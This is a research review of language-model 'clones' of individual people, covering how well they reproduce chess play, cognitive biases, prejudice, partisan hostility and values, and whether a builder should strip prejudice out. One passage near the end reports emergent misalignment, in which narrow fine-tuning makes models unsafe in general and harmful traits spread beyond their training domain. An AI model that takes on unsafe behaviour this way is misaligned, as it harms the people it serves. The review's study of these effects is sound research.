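With 20 games from each new player, Maia4All raised accuracy from a baseline of 51.4% to 53.2%. The earlier method achieved about the same gain with 5,000 games, although the players and base models were different. Using 500 games instead of 20 raised Maia4All's accuracy only to 53.7%. The five-point gain in the earlier study came from players with 40,000 games.

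A clone made from 20 games also relies heavily on the prototypes. It may blunder in a type of endgame because similar players do, even if the new player has never reached one. This is a more refined form of the stereotyping seen in survey clones. Average accuracy across all moves doesn't distinguish these borrowed errors from the player's own.

### Is matching moves the right test?

Tang and colleagues point out that the highest possible accuracy is far below 100% because an amateur doesn't always make the same move in the same position. As the arithmetic above shows, a clone also scores higher if it is more consistent than the person it copies.

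In *Toward Modeling Player-Specific Chess Behaviors*, Sogliuzzo, Rautureau and Piette (2026) therefore propose comparing the overall distribution of moves. They built models of 16 leading players of the past, including Bobby Fischer and Garry Kasparov. They converted each move into a point on a two-dimensional map, divided the map into a 15-by-15 grid and measured the distance between the player's and the model's distributions over the grid, where 0 means identical and 1 means no overlap.

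| Model | Moves matched | Distance from the player's training games |
|---|---|---|
| General model for strong players | 45.0% | 0.159 |
| Model fine-tuned on the player | 45.5% | 0.141 |
| Fine-tuned model that also looks ahead | 26.3% | 0.101 |
| The player's own other games | – | 0.046 |

When the model also searched through possible continuations before moving, it matched far fewer of the player's moves, but its overall distribution of moves came closer to the player's. Sogliuzzo and colleagues take this as evidence that move-matching is a poor measure of style. They also warn that search and the compression of moves onto a map may make the distributions look more alike simply by smoothing them.

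The comparison is also flawed because the researchers had the fine-tuned model play its most likely move in every position, which removes much of the variety it had learned. Sampling moves from the model might have reduced the distance without any search. The researchers left for future work a test of whether the clones blundered as often as their source players. Search favors moves that lead to good positions, so it may well remove mistakes the player would have made.

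Even the best result in the table, an average distance of 0.101 between clones with search and their source players, isn't very close. The two most similar real players were also 0.101 apart.

Move-matching tests whether a clone predicts a person's particular decisions, but not whether it errs as often as the person does. To test that, a researcher would sample the clone's moves and compare how often, how badly and in which kinds of position the clone and the person blunder.

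### What chess has and surveys lack

The earlier method needed 5,000 games, or about 200,000 decisions, while the Twin-2K-500 survey asked each person just over 500 questions. With 200 decisions in one kind of position, a researcher can estimate a 30% error rate with a standard error of about 3 percentage points. With five related survey questions, the standard error would be about 20 points, too large to tell an occasional slip from a habit.

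Chess also has agreed right answers. When a clone and its source person choose different moves, the researcher can tell whether the clone found a better move or made a different but equally bad mistake, whereas if they give different answers about trust in the news, the researcher can record only a mismatch. Some survey tasks, such as reasoning problems, do have right answers, but each person solves only a few of them.

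Researchers can ask the same survey question twice, but chess positions rarely recur after the opening, so researchers have to group similar positions to find out which errors a player repeats. They also learn little about ignorance from chess, because both players can see the whole board. A clone built on a language model may state facts that the person it copies never learned, and the model may introduce cognitive biases of its own.

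## Cognitive biases and gaps in knowledge

A clone built on a language model usually knows more than the person it copies and makes fewer errors of judgment. In one part of the mega-study, Peng and colleagues asked 400 Americans what various charges were for, such as a hotel's resort fee or a car rental company's concession recovery fee. The participants chose the right definition from four options 51.75% of the time, and their clones did so 99.88% of the time.

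The clones did not show ignorance about fees, even though the prompt instructed the model to account for "human cognitive limitations, uncertainty, and biases" and included the person's answers to cognitive tests and classic experiments on biased judgment.

The decoding rule explains little of the gap, because these clones sampled their answers at a temperature of 0.7 instead of always giving the most likely one. At that temperature, a model that gave the right definition a probability of 0.52 and each wrong one 0.16 would have scored about 64%. The model must therefore have greatly overestimated how much people know.

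After each definition, participants rated how fair the fee was. The clones' average rating was almost the same as people's, at 3.27 against 3.28 on a seven-point scale. However, the survey had just shown everyone the correct definition, so we can't tell from this result whether a clone can form the opinion of someone who doesn't know what a fee is for.

Hyper-rationality probably has several causes. A prompt can't remove what a model learned in training, so the model can only answer as if it lacked that knowledge. To do this well, it must infer which facts a particular person lacks, and a few hundred survey answers contain little evidence about that. Post-training also rewards correct answers. Finally, the training text includes the famous experiments on human error, usually with an explanation of the right answer. A model that recognizes one of these experiments may avoid the error or may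 repeat the published result.

### Sixteen classic experiments

A cognitive bias is a systematic error that many people share. The Twin-2K-500 survey repeated 16 well-known experiments on such biases. When Toubia and colleagues ran the same experiments on clones built with GPT-4.1-mini, the clones reproduced about half the effects. For example, like people, the clones were more willing to drive to another store for a discount when it was a larger share of the price. But they rated a surgeon's decision as correct whether or not the operation succeeded, while people judged it more harshly after a failure.

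Zhang and Ma (2026) repeated this test with six other models in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*. Clones built with DeepSeek V4-Flash showed 11 of the effects, the most of any of the six. Clones built with two older DeepSeek models, V3-0324 and V3.1, showed 7 each, those built with Qwen 2.5 Max or gpt-oss-120b showed 6, and those built with Gemma-4-31B-it showed 5. The V4-Flash clones were slightly less accurate overall than those built with the two older DeepSeek models, so accuracy is a poor guide to whether a clone shares human biases.

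| Task | People | Clones |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate the number of African countries after seeing a high or low number | Estimates move toward that number | 93% to 99.95% give the correct answer, 54 (three models) |
| Decide on a vaccine with a 5% risk of death against a flu with a 10% risk | About 45% refuse | 0.2% to 9.4% refuse (five models) |
| Guess a series of random outcomes, one of them likelier | 30% always guess the likelier one | Always guess the likelier one (all six models) |
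| Choose a safe or a risky option, described as gains or as losses | Take more risks when the options are losses | No difference (three DeepSeek models) |
| Plan purchases after spending money that is already gone | Plan more purchases | Plan fewer purchases (five models) |

The first task tests *anchoring*, the pull of an irrelevant number on a later estimate. A clone that recalls the figure 54 has nothing to estimate, so the irrelevant number has no effect. Toubia and colleagues' clones also nearly always answered 54, but they showed anchoring when asked for the height of the tallest redwood. Perhaps the model had a less definite figure for the tree's height. Zhang and Ma suggest repeating such tasks with invented or newly learned facts, which would show whether recall removes the bias.

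The guessing task tests for *probability matching*. If 70% of cards are red, someone who always guesses red will be right 70% of the time, but someone who guesses red on 70% of the cards will be right only 58% of the time. Many people mix their guesses anyway, but none of the clones did.

The vaccine figures also show that most people who refused had clones that did not. Even with the model that refused most often, at 9.4%, at most about a fifth of these people could have had a clone that refused. Superior reasoning may not fully explain this. Toubia and colleagues, whose clones refused 4% of the time, suspect that clones trust the medical profession more than people do, which would also explain the surgeon's favorable ratings.

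Some departures from human behavior were irrational errors that the model added. A rational clone would ignore money already spent, but it influenced five of the six models, in the opposite direction from people. Clones built with Qwen 2.5 Max also judged risky things to be more beneficial, whereas people tend to judge them less beneficial.

The count of 16 is only a rough score, because matching people doesn't always require a bias. In one problem, participants judge how likely someone is to be an engineer after being told how many of the 100 people in a group are engineers, which is 30 in one version and 70 in the other. In the original experiment, people largely ignored these numbers. The people in Twin-2K-500 used them, so a clone could match them there by reasoning correctly.

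### Reproducing a bias or reciting a finding

A clone can also show a bias because the model's training data describes it. Peng and colleagues tested this possibility with the *default effect*, people's tendency to stay with a preselected option. All 600 participants in this part of the mega-study faced two choices with a default. The first was an organ donation question taken word for word from a famous 2003 experiment. The second, between a cheap and a green energy supplier, was adapted from an older study and used new company names.

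The clones did not reproduce their source persons' responses to defaults in either the organ donation task or the energy task. In the organ donation task, the default had no detectable effect on people but a large effect on their clones. Among those enrolled as donors by default, 61% of people and 88% of clones stayed enrolled. In the energy task, people were clearly more likely to choose the green supplier when it was the default, but the clones showed no reliable effect.

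A clone can recite a finding if it recognizes the experiment, but it reproduces the bias only if the same tendency also appears in situations nobody has written about. A researcher who checked the clones against the published organ donation result would have mistaken recitation for a weakness the clones shared with humans.

One pair of tasks is weak evidence, especially as the two differ in topic and the energy task was only slightly altered. But other parts of the mega-study fit the same explanation. Earlier research had found that prompting people to think about accuracy made them better at choosing true political news over false when sharing. With entertainment headlines, such prompts had no effect on the people in the mega-study but made the clones much more discerning, as the earlier research would predict.

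The *attraction effect* occurs when adding a clearly inferior third product to a choice of two makes the product it most resembles more popular. Peng and colleagues tested for it with newly written choices between printers, televisions and phone plans, which the model could not have seen in training. People showed the effect, but the clones did not. The clones also showed no *compromise effect*, a preference for the middle option. Peng and colleagues count this as a failure, which is unfair because the people in the study didn't show the effect overall either, so a faithful clone shouldn't.

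In *Mimicry without understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) directly changed what a model had read. They offered GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 coin tosses that would win $6 or lose some other amount, without asking them to imitate a specific person. The choices give an estimate of *loss aversion*, the weight on losses relative to gains. A model that accepts a possible loss of $4 but rejects one of $5 has a loss aversion between 6/5 and 6/4, or about 1.35.

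With no research paper in the prompt, GPT-4o had a loss aversion value of 1.09, which means it weighted losses and gains almost equally. The value rose to 1.79 when the prompt included the abstract of a paper that reported an average of 1.96 in people, even though that paper describes loss aversion as a bias. With the abstract of a paper that reported 1.07, the value was 1.04.

The model was instructed to answer using only the paper, so the result partly measures obedience. A companion experiment without that instruction is more convincing. Models read about an invented experiment in which people were either loss averse or attracted to gambles, and the models' own choices moved in the same direction. The size of the invented experiment, 43 participants or 10,583, made almost no difference.

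When someone tries to correct a clone's hyper-rationality by describing human biases in the prompt, the clone may show those biases at the strength described, regardless of the source person's own biases.

### Training on human choices

If post-training teaches a model to be correct, training it on what people do might bring human errors back. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled Psych-201 for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (2026). The dataset contains about 26 million responses by 208,021 participants in hundreds of behavioral experiments. The researchers measured how much probability each model gave to these responses.

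This measure heavily penalizes hyper-rationality. If people make an error 30% of the time and a model gives it a probability of 1%, the model's average penalty is 1.39, compared with 0.61 for a model that assigns the correct 30%.

Models with post-training fit human behavior worse than the same models without it in almost every comparison. The fit fell by an average of 0.11 standard deviations with training to follow instructions and 0.14 with training to reason step by step. These effects were small but appeared in all three model families, and they were largest in experiments on language and reasoning.

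Post-training makes a model's answers less varied, and it must also change which answers the model favors. The loss of variety could have produced the worse fit by itself, but then the model's most likely answer should have matched people's as often as before, and it matched less often.

Binz and colleagues then evaluated Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on an earlier, smaller collection of experiments (Binz, Akata and colleagues, *Centaur*, 2024). On tasks outside its training data, Centaur fit human behavior better by 0.28 standard deviations. So further training can make a model either more or less human-like.

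This is good evidence that training on human choices helps, but it doesn't show directly that the errors return. The measure covers right and wrong responses together, so a model can improve on it without refusing more vaccines. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) argues that judging a fine-tuned model requires examining its training data carefully. This matters especially for biases, because a model trained on many psychology experiments may have learned only how people behave in those experiments.

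When Peng and colleagues used Centaur as the base model for clones in the mega-study, however, it did worse than GPT-4.1. They suggest that the older Llama model Centaur is built on may be too weak, or that their questions differed too much from the experiments in its training data.

### The average bias and this person's bias

Suppose a builder corrects the vaccine clones so that 45% of them refuse, the same rate as their source persons, but picks those clones at random. The clones then match their source persons only 50.5% of the time (0.45² + 0.55²), while clones that always accept match them 55% of the time. Assigning errors to the wrong people therefore makes the clones more realistic as a population but less accurate as copies of individuals.

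Most of the evidence so far concerns average bias. In 11 of the 16 classic experiments, each participant sees only one version of the question. A person's anchoring bias, for example, is the difference between the estimates they would give after seeing a high number and after seeing a low one, but the experiment records only one of those estimates. Such experiments can show that a group of clones is as biased on average as a group of people, but not that a particular clone is as biased as the person it copies.

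Researchers can still calculate the correlation across people for each task. Zhang and Ma found that, even for models that reproduced several average effects, most of these correlations were below 0.30 and about half of the tasks had correlations no better than random answers would produce. In the default tasks, the clones matched 69% of people's choices about energy and 58% of their choices about organ donation, so they predicted individuals better in the task where they did not show the group's bias.

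Binz and colleagues also tested whether predictions of a participant's responses improved when they added the participant's age, gender, nationality, education, clinical diagnoses and questionnaire answers, where available. The effect was between −0.02 and 0.02 standard deviations, which is practically nothing. This information was much less detailed than a two-hour interview, so the result is better evidence about demographic personas than about the best current clones.

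A proper test would give each person many versions of the same problem, with different numbers and stories, on at least two occasions. Researchers could then identify who is reliably prone to anchoring and see whether those people's clones are too. Psych-201 may already contain enough data to start, because many of its experiments record a long series of choices by each participant.

### Whether better models will solve this

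These may be temporary failures of weak models. Predicting an error is an intellectual task, so a more capable model should be better at recognizing that a particular person probably doesn't know how many countries Africa has. DeepSeek's progress from 7 effects to 11 supports this view.

Other evidence suggests that greater capability isn't enough. Gemma-4-31B-it reproduced fewer effects than the older DeepSeek models. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did no better overall than GPT-4.1 in the mega-study. The 2026 version of Park and colleagues' study used a newer model than the 2024 version, but its clones were still hyper-rational in the economic games, even when given an interview and survey answers.

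Psych-201 suggests why the trend is mixed. Without post-training, newer models in the Qwen family predicted human behavior better than older ones. But instruction training made the predictions worse, and the drop grew from 0.02 standard deviations in Qwen2 to 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. Newer models learn more about how people behave, but their post-training steers them further away from behaving that way.

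The effect of post-training also varies by bias. *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) reviews earlier studies in which some intuitive errors of older GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT, while training to follow instructions introduced other biases. Rewording a choice had less influence on two models trained to reason, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1, but they showed no comparable improvement on other biases. Replacing a clone's base model may therefore remove some of the source person's biases and add others the person never had.

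Improving AI assistants will probably not be enough to make them better clones, because companies train them to give correct answers, and a clone has to reproduce a person's mistakes. The more promising approach is to start with a strong model that has had no post-training and train it on human choices. The resulting model could make the errors that people typically make, but the builder would still need evidence of which errors the person being cloned makes.

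## Prejudice, hostility and other harmful attitudes

A harmful attitude, such as prejudice, is a flaw because of what it does to other people, whereas getting the number of African countries wrong hurts nobody. The attitude doesn't have to rest on a mistake, since someone can despise their neighbors without getting any fact about them wrong.

Psychologists have studied *symbolic racism* for decades. *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?* (2025) describes it as prejudice against Black Americans, rooted in the belief that they violate values such as discipline and hard work. People with this attitude tend to think that discrimination has ended and that Black people demand too much. The attitude is linked to their views on racial policy and election candidates. Racial prejudice also leads some white families to leave mixed neighborhoods, which adds to housing segregation.

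Holding an attitude, voicing it and acting on it are different things. A landlord may distrust immigrants without complaining about them to a friend or turning down an immigrant's application. Many people never act on such an attitude because of the law, their conscience or what colleagues would think. A clone that accurately reproduces someone's beliefs can therefore still mispredict their actions.

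These attitudes are stable enough to test a clone against. *Subscriptions and external links help drive resentful users to alternative and extremist YouTube videos* (2022) compared Americans' answers from 2018 and 2020. The correlation between the two years was 0.92 for racial resentment, a close relative of symbolic racism, and 0.79 for hostile sexism. If the answers changed only because of noise, a clone that perfectly predicted the stable part of each attitude would correlate with people's answers at about 0.96 and 0.89, respectively.

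### Clones that are too mild

In the mega-study, clones tracked the people they were modeled on less closely when one answer to a question clearly makes a person look better. Peng and colleagues also found signs that the clones chose the more respectable answer too often. The clones were more likely than people to say that others are fair and can be trusted, and they expressed more willingness to pay taxes to improve everyone's health care.

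The clones were also friendlier to technology than their human counterparts, accepting hiring algorithms more readily and seeing online targeting as less of a privacy intrusion. They reported using Netflix and TikTok less, however. Their attitudes were generally kind, but they marked down creative ideas for coming from humans. Peng and colleagues suspect that the training text, post-training or the instructions that come with the model explain these differences, but their data can't separate these causes.

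A lean to the political left does not fully explain this drift. On the 92 survey questions whose answers were related to people's ideology, Park and colleagues found that clones given both an interview and survey answers leaned conservative by 0.01 standard deviations, practically nothing, and demographic personas leaned liberal by 0.03. Errors in opposite directions can still average out to near zero, though, and these clones' opinions did follow ideology too closely. Trust in other people is also not very partisan, so a clone could be too trusting without leaning left.

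Clones were also not always kinder than people when money was involved. Park and colleagues' prompted clones were hyper-rational in the economic games, while their fine-tuned model erred the other way, contributing more than people did. A clone that gives generous answers to a questionnaire therefore won't necessarily be generous with money.

Clones may also avoid strong negative opinions. Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Human-Likeness of LLM-Driven Digital Twins*, gave 500 clones from the Twin-2K-500 dataset a ten-item scale of distrust in the health care system. The clones rarely chose extreme answers, and their answers had on average about half the spread of people's. They showed less distrust than people on six items and more on four. The largest difference was on the item about receiving high-quality care, where distrust averaged 1.42 out of 5 for clones and 2.64 for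 people.

Distrust of doctors mostly harms the person who holds it, so this is only indirect evidence about prejudice. The comparison is also weak because the human answers came from 400 jurors in Philadelphia, in a study published in 2004, not from the people the clones copied. The narrow spread fits the other studies, but the differences in average distrust could partly reflect the city or the two decades in between.

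Fictional characters allow a more direct test of whether models can portray bad people. For *Too Good to be Bad* (2025), Yi, Jiang and colleagues selected 800 characters from books, 200 at each of four moral levels. They gave 18 model versions a character's profile and a scene, and told them to play the part as an expert actor. Another language model listed the ways each portrayal was out of character and rated each inconsistency from 1 to 5. A portrayal's score started at 5, fell by half the sum of these ratings plus a tenth of the highest, and rose by 0.15 for each turn of dialogue.

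| Type of character | Average score |
|---|---|
| Moral paragons, such as Jean Valjean | 3.21 |
| Flawed but good | 3.14 |
| Egoists | 2.71 |
| Villains, such as Joffrey Baratheon | 2.62 |

Most of the decline came between flawed-but-good characters and egoists. Ordinary selfishness was apparently enough to cause most of it, and malice added little. Letting the models reason before answering did not help.

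Yi and colleagues blame models' difficulty playing villains on safety training, which teaches models not to deceive or manipulate. Their ranking gives this some support. Claude Opus 4.1 was near the top of a general chatbot leaderboard but came 16th of 18 at playing villains. However, they did not compare the same model with and without safety training, and their analysis of individual traits supports their explanation less clearly than they suggest. Models played deceitful villains badly, but they played loyal villains even worse, and they had more trouble with loyal heroes than with cruel villains.

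The models did not always make villains milder. In one scene, a scheming fairy queen tries to get into a rival king's tower. One version of Claude Opus 4.1 turned their battle of wits into a shouting match with open insults and physical threats. A clone of a manipulative boss might similarly come out loud and angry, which would misrepresent the boss even if the clone were about as unpleasant overall.

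Language models can also keep an opinion while removing the hostility. *Large Language Models Polarize Ideologically but Moderate Affectively in Online Political Discourse* (2026) argues that comments written with a model's help can reinforce a political viewpoint but are less likely to contain insults. A clone that writes someone's posts could likewise express the person's real position more politely than they would.

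### Clones that are too harsh

Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026), in *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, found exaggerated hostility in models that played real respondents from the American National Election Studies, a long-running survey of voters. The researchers turned each person's answers into prompt statements such as "You are a strong Democrat." On a scale from 0 to 100, a rating of 10 or below for a party or politician became a statement that the person hated that party or politician, and a rating of 90 or above became a statement of love.

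The models, playing Democrats and Republicans, then rated both parties on the same scale. The gap between ratings of their own party and the other was 15 points wider than in the survey. When asked about character, every simulated Democrat called Republicans hypocritical, selfish and mean, and every simulated Republican said the same of Democrats.

Michailidis and colleagues also put 500 of these simulated people on an imitation of Twitter and let them choose whom to follow. Almost no ties formed between the parties, whereas 21.5% of ties in a real network of American legislators crossed party lines. The researchers then removed political statements from the prompts step by step, but kept each person's ideology and the issues that mattered to them.

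| Statements removed | Gap in feelings toward the parties | Judgments of character | Following the other party |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 points too wide | Own side good, other side bad | Almost never |
| Loves and hates | Matches the survey | No change | No change |
| Party identity as well | Too narrow | Less one-sided | Much more common |
| Past vote as well | Too narrow | Less one-sided | More common still |

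Their explanation is that a survey records a person's position on everything but not how much they care. Someone may dislike the other party intensely when a pollster asks and not think about it again for a month. Once the answer is in a prompt, the model treats it as an instruction that always applies. Michailidis and colleagues suggest that interviews might reduce the problem because people bring up what matters to them.

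This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared party averages and did not match each simulated person to the real person it was based on. The results therefore don't show which individuals the models made too hostile. The real networks also consisted of politicians and people who follow them. Most of the detailed results come from GPT-4o-mini, an older, small model, although three other models showed the same pattern.

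A clone can also be unfair to its source person by filling gaps with stereotypes. In this case, the prejudice comes from the model and targets the source person, rather than being copied from them. Alexander, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents*, had GPT-5.4 play invented people from different groups and make everyday decisions. Native American and Pacific Islander characters chose formal channels, such as an online booking portal, 39.9% of the time, compared with 57.4% for white, Black and Asian characters.

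Alexander and colleagues collected 506 decisions with such differences. They searched for these cases and discarded scenarios without a clear difference, so the number doesn't measure how common stereotyping is. The characters were also invented, and a long interview could correct some of the assumptions. Clones are still a concern because an assistant that books childcare or answers messages makes many small choices that nobody mentioned in the interview.

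Fine-tuning can also make a clone too harsh. Training a model in one domain can change its behavior in others, as in *emergent misalignment*, where narrow training makes a model unsafe in general. In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) found that how often a model shows a trained behavior within the training domain roughly predicts how often it shows it elsewhere. The relationship was nearly linear after a standard transformation of both rates, and Qwen and Llama models of different sizes shared it.

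Training for less time or at a lower learning rate made the behavior spread less, but mainly because the model had learned less of it. Training only the later layers of the network worked better for unsafe behavior, because models still learned it in the intended domain but showed less of it in others.

The same process could affect a clone fine-tuned on a narrow record of one person. If the record consists mainly of someone's angry emails about a lawsuit, the clone might be just as hostile when a neighbor asks about parking. Facts about a person could have a similar effect if the model associates those facts with a particular outlook. It is unclear how often this happens with ordinary people's records.

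A model's earlier training can also affect how far a trait spreads beyond its intended context. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), researchers taught models new behavior that appeared only after certain opening words. When an earlier round of fine-tuning had changed the model's default behavior, the new behavior spread more widely to cases without those words. Companies often fine-tune a model several times, so a clone's builder may not know how well a trait will stay confined to its intended context.

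### Few tests on matched individuals

Few studies have directly tested clones of particular people for racism, sexism or partisan hostility, and there may be none for sexism. The closest is a second experiment by Wang and colleagues, which used a study of 1,056 American Democrats and Republicans. Participants had rated how warmly they felt toward each party and how evolved and civilized they considered its members, and had guessed how the other party would answer. Both parties expressed similar levels of prejudice, but each thought the other was about twice as negative as it was.

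Six language models predicted these answers from basic facts about each participant, such as party, ideology, age and income. Wang and colleagues then measured how well the predictions correlated with people's actual answers within each party. The average correlation ranged from 0.02 for the small model Llama 3.1 8B to 0.22 for GPT-5.4. These averages mix a person's own prejudice with guesses about the other side's, so they don't measure either one alone.

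Qwen3.8-27B predicted averages most accurately. Its figures were off by 16 points on average, compared with 23 for GPT-5.4. People overestimated the other side's hostility by 24 to 38 points, depending on the measure, so even Qwen3.8-27B's error was about half the size of the effect.

*Survey Transfer Learning* (2025) tested a language model on a question about racial resentment, again from demographic facts and party. The model correctly predicted whether people agreed with the statement 62% of the time. Its reported error rates imply that about 54% of people agreed and that the model predicted agreement for about 57%, so the overall rate was nearly right even though many individual predictions were wrong. (Agreement isn't always the more resentful answer, since the study's two statements on race point in opposite directions.)

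A simple neural network trained on other people's survey answers was right 76% to 83% of the time on the two resentment questions. The paper's text gives a figure of more than 90%, but its tables do not support that. The network's training data included answers to the questions it was predicting, which gave it a large advantage over the language model.

Both studies used personas close to demographic ones, so they provide little evidence about clones built from a two-hour interview. A better test would start with people who have answered the racial resentment and hostile sexism scales twice. Researchers would build clones from interviews that don't directly mention race or gender, then compare each clone's scores with those of the person it imitates. They would also have to test behavior, perhaps by having the people and their clones choose among fictitious tenants or job applicants.

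### Whether to remove the attitude

Suppose that a clone has picked up its source person's prejudice. The argument for keeping it has three premises:

1. People who consult a clone take its answers as evidence of what the source person would say or do.
2. The prejudice affects some of those answers.
3. Without the prejudice, the clone would get those answers wrong, and its users would not know which ones.

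It follows that a cleaned-up clone misinforms research and misrepresents the person.

The first premise is true of most clones, because their builders sell or publish them as copies. A clear notice about what was removed would weaken that premise. The second has good support, since racial resentment is stable and related to opinions about policy and candidates. If a builder removed racial resentment from the clones of a town's residents, the clones would probably also mispredict how the residents would vote on new housing.

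The third premise compares the cleaned-up clone with an accurate one, but a builder's actual clone may not be accurate. Suppose that 30 of 100 people hold a prejudice and 30 of their 100 clones express it. If holding the prejudice correlates with having a clone that expresses it at 0.2, about the average in the mega-study, only 13 of those 30 clones copy people who hold the prejudice, and the other 17 attribute it to people who don't. For 27 of the 30 clones to be right, the correlation would have to be about 0.86.

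Removing the prejudice from all 100 clones would misrepresent 30 people. Leaving it in would misrepresent 34, because the clones falsely portray 17 people as prejudiced and miss the prejudice of another 17. At this accuracy, removing it represents individuals slightly more faithfully but hides the group's prejudice entirely. Leaving it in represents individuals better only when the correlation is above about 0.29.

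The argument for removing the prejudice starts from what a clone can do:

1. A clone that acts for someone can harm people who have no say in its use.
2. It may cause harm that the source person would not, because people often hold back.
3. Removing the prejudice prevents this harm.
4. Preventing the harm is worth the loss of fidelity.

The first premise applies only to clones that deal with other people or make decisions about them. The second is the most important, and the simulated Twitter users fit it well, because the models turned a dislike people had reported in a survey into a rule for nearly every choice of whom to follow. A person who admits to a prejudice in a confidential interview may work hard not to act on it, but a clone with the admission in its prompt may have no record of that effort.

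Two findings weaken the third premise. When Michailidis and colleagues removed the statements about love and hate, the models' ratings of the parties became realistic, but the models still followed no one from the other side. An earlier study that Alexander and colleagues build on found bias in models' actions even when their statements showed little. A filter that checks only the clone's words could therefore leave the harmful decisions in place and make them harder to notice.

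A filter also requires someone to decide what counts as harmful. Alexander and colleagues asked 500 people to pick which of the model's biased decisions most deserved review. In one case, female characters were more likely than male ones to set off a siren when they met a stranger. One participant objected that this portrayed women as too fearful, and another found it realistic. Defining harm by its effect on others helps, but opposition to a welfare program also affects other people, and a filter that removed it would misrepresent a large share of the public.

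The fourth premise depends on how people use the clone.

The case for keeping the attitude is strong when the clone is a research respondent, because it fills in a questionnaire and has no contact with anyone it could insult or turn away. If a city wants to know how much hostility a refugee shelter would face, clones without hostility are useless. But hostility that the real people don't have can also do damage, for example if a platform redesigns its feed because simulated users refused to talk to each other. Researchers should leave the attitude in, check the clones' answers against real ones, and avoid publishing what any single clone says about its source person's prejudices.

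Suppose a manager's clone screens job applications. The manager privately looks down on people without degrees but follows the company's rules and hires them fairly. If the clone's decisions reflect that contempt, they are harmful and also misrepresent how the manager acts, so removing the contempt makes the clone more faithful. If the manager does discriminate, removing the contempt makes the clone less faithful, but that loss is worth accepting because an employer has no legitimate use for an accurate copy of the discrimination. In that case, the company should stop describing the results as the manager's own judgment. It should also test the clone's decisions on matched applications, because polite rejection letters don't show that the decisions were fair.

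**A memorial chatbot** is the hardest of the three cases. It might imitate a grandfather who never accepted his daughter's marriage to a man of another religion. If the clone warmly congratulated the couple, it would misrepresent something that shaped the family, and a grandchild who never met him might believe it. But a clone that keeps his hostility can produce insults he never spoke, and he can no longer apologize or change his mind. Who is responsible for those insults depends partly on consent.

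It helps here to distinguish holding an attitude from voicing it. The chatbot can acknowledge the grandfather's attitude when someone asks about it, preferably by quoting what he said or wrote, without bringing it up unprompted or inventing new attacks. Ordinary conversation would be somewhat less realistic for the family, since the real man might have raised the subject at every dinner. A builder who accepts that loss should tell the family about it before their first conversation with the chatbot.

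## Whether a clone's values hold in situations its source never faced

A chatbot that imitates a dead grandfather can quote what he said about his daughter's marriage. But a grandchild may ask what he would have thought of a job that didn't exist in his lifetime. To answer that, the clone has to copy not only his recorded responses but also his values, meaning the considerations that determined his choices and would have determined new ones.

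### Two rules that fit one record

Suppose Nora, a bookkeeper, has had 200 recorded chances to gain by deceiving someone and has told the truth every time. A colleague checks her books, so someone could have discovered a lie in any of the 200 cases. Her record fits the rules "never deceive" and "never deceive when someone could discover it" equally well.

The likelihood objective can't distinguish between these rules. Both give probability 1 to everything Nora did, so both have a log-likelihood of zero, and another 2,000 checked transactions would not change that. The rules differ only where nobody could find out what Nora did, for example when a customer accidentally pays twice in cash and leaves no name. Under one rule Nora tries to find the customer, and under the other she keeps the money.

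A clone's prediction then depends on the probabilities the model assigned before it had any information about Nora. If its training text suggests that 70% of people with spotless records would stay honest when unobserved, the clone will give Nora's honesty a probability of 70% based on other people. Companies also train their assistants to be honest during post-training, which probably raises that figure, so the clone might return the money for reasons unrelated to Nora.

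Seeing Nora return a wallet she found on an empty street would help more than the 200 observations. If people who never deceive return such a wallet 95% of the time and people who fear discovery return it 20% of the time, a 50% probability that she follows "never deceive" rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.20), or about 83%. Asking her what she would do is less informative because both kinds of people would probably say they would return the wallet. Clones built from interviews may have predicted choices in economic games poorly for a similar reason.

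### People may follow neither rule

Nora may also have no general rule about honesty for a clone to copy, because a person's honesty may depend heavily on the situation. In the 1920s, the psychologists Hugh Hartshorne and Mark May gave thousands of American schoolchildren opportunities to cheat, lie and steal in different settings. Children who cheated in one setting were often honest in another, and the average correlation between tests was about 0.23. Walter Mischel drew on such findings in *Personality and Assessment* (1968) to argue that personality measures rarely correlate above about 0.30 with behavior in a particular situation.

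Seymour Epstein replied in 1979 that a single act is an unreliable measure of a person, but averages over many occasions are stable. If behavior in any two situations correlates at 0.23, a person's average over 20 situations will correlate with their average over 20 others at (20 × 0.23) / (1 + 19 × 0.23), or about 0.86. A clone could therefore correctly predict Nora's average honesty over a year and still be wrong about what she would do with the customer's cash.

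Another reply came partly from Mischel, who in the 1990s reported with Yuichi Shoda and Jack Wright on children whom observers had watched for weeks at a summer camp. Two children could be equally aggressive overall, but one might regularly become aggressive when an adult gave a warning and not when other children teased, while the other did the reverse. The researchers described such children as having stable "if–then" patterns, meaning that behavior that looks inconsistent across situations is predictable within each.

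The survey evidence best fits the if–then view, which is also the least convenient for anyone building a clone. In Twin-2K-500, most of what was stable in people's answers was specific to the question rather than part of a general tendency. If conduct works the same way, a record of how Nora treats her employer may be little help in predicting how she treats the tax office. A clone that applied one principle of honesty everywhere would be a less faithful copy because it would be more consistent than she is.

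### What carries over

Clones reproduce people's political opinions better than most other things about them. Ahn and colleagues found that for ten Twin-2K-500 questions about support for particular policies, person-by-item signal made up 55.7% of the variance in people's deviations, and the clones recovered 13.4 percentage points of that, or about a quarter. For 29 questions from outside the policy task, the signal made up a similar share, 49.7%, but the clones recovered only 0.4 points, or less than 1% of it.

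The contrast probably reflects what the model could learn from other people. The records include party and ideology, and any large body of text shows which policies conservatives and liberals tend to support. Far less text connects someone's questionnaire answers with how harshly they judge a surgeon after a failed operation. The 13.4 points may therefore come more from knowledge of political groups than from understanding each person's values. Researchers could check this by testing whether the clones still predict policy views among people who share a party and ideology.

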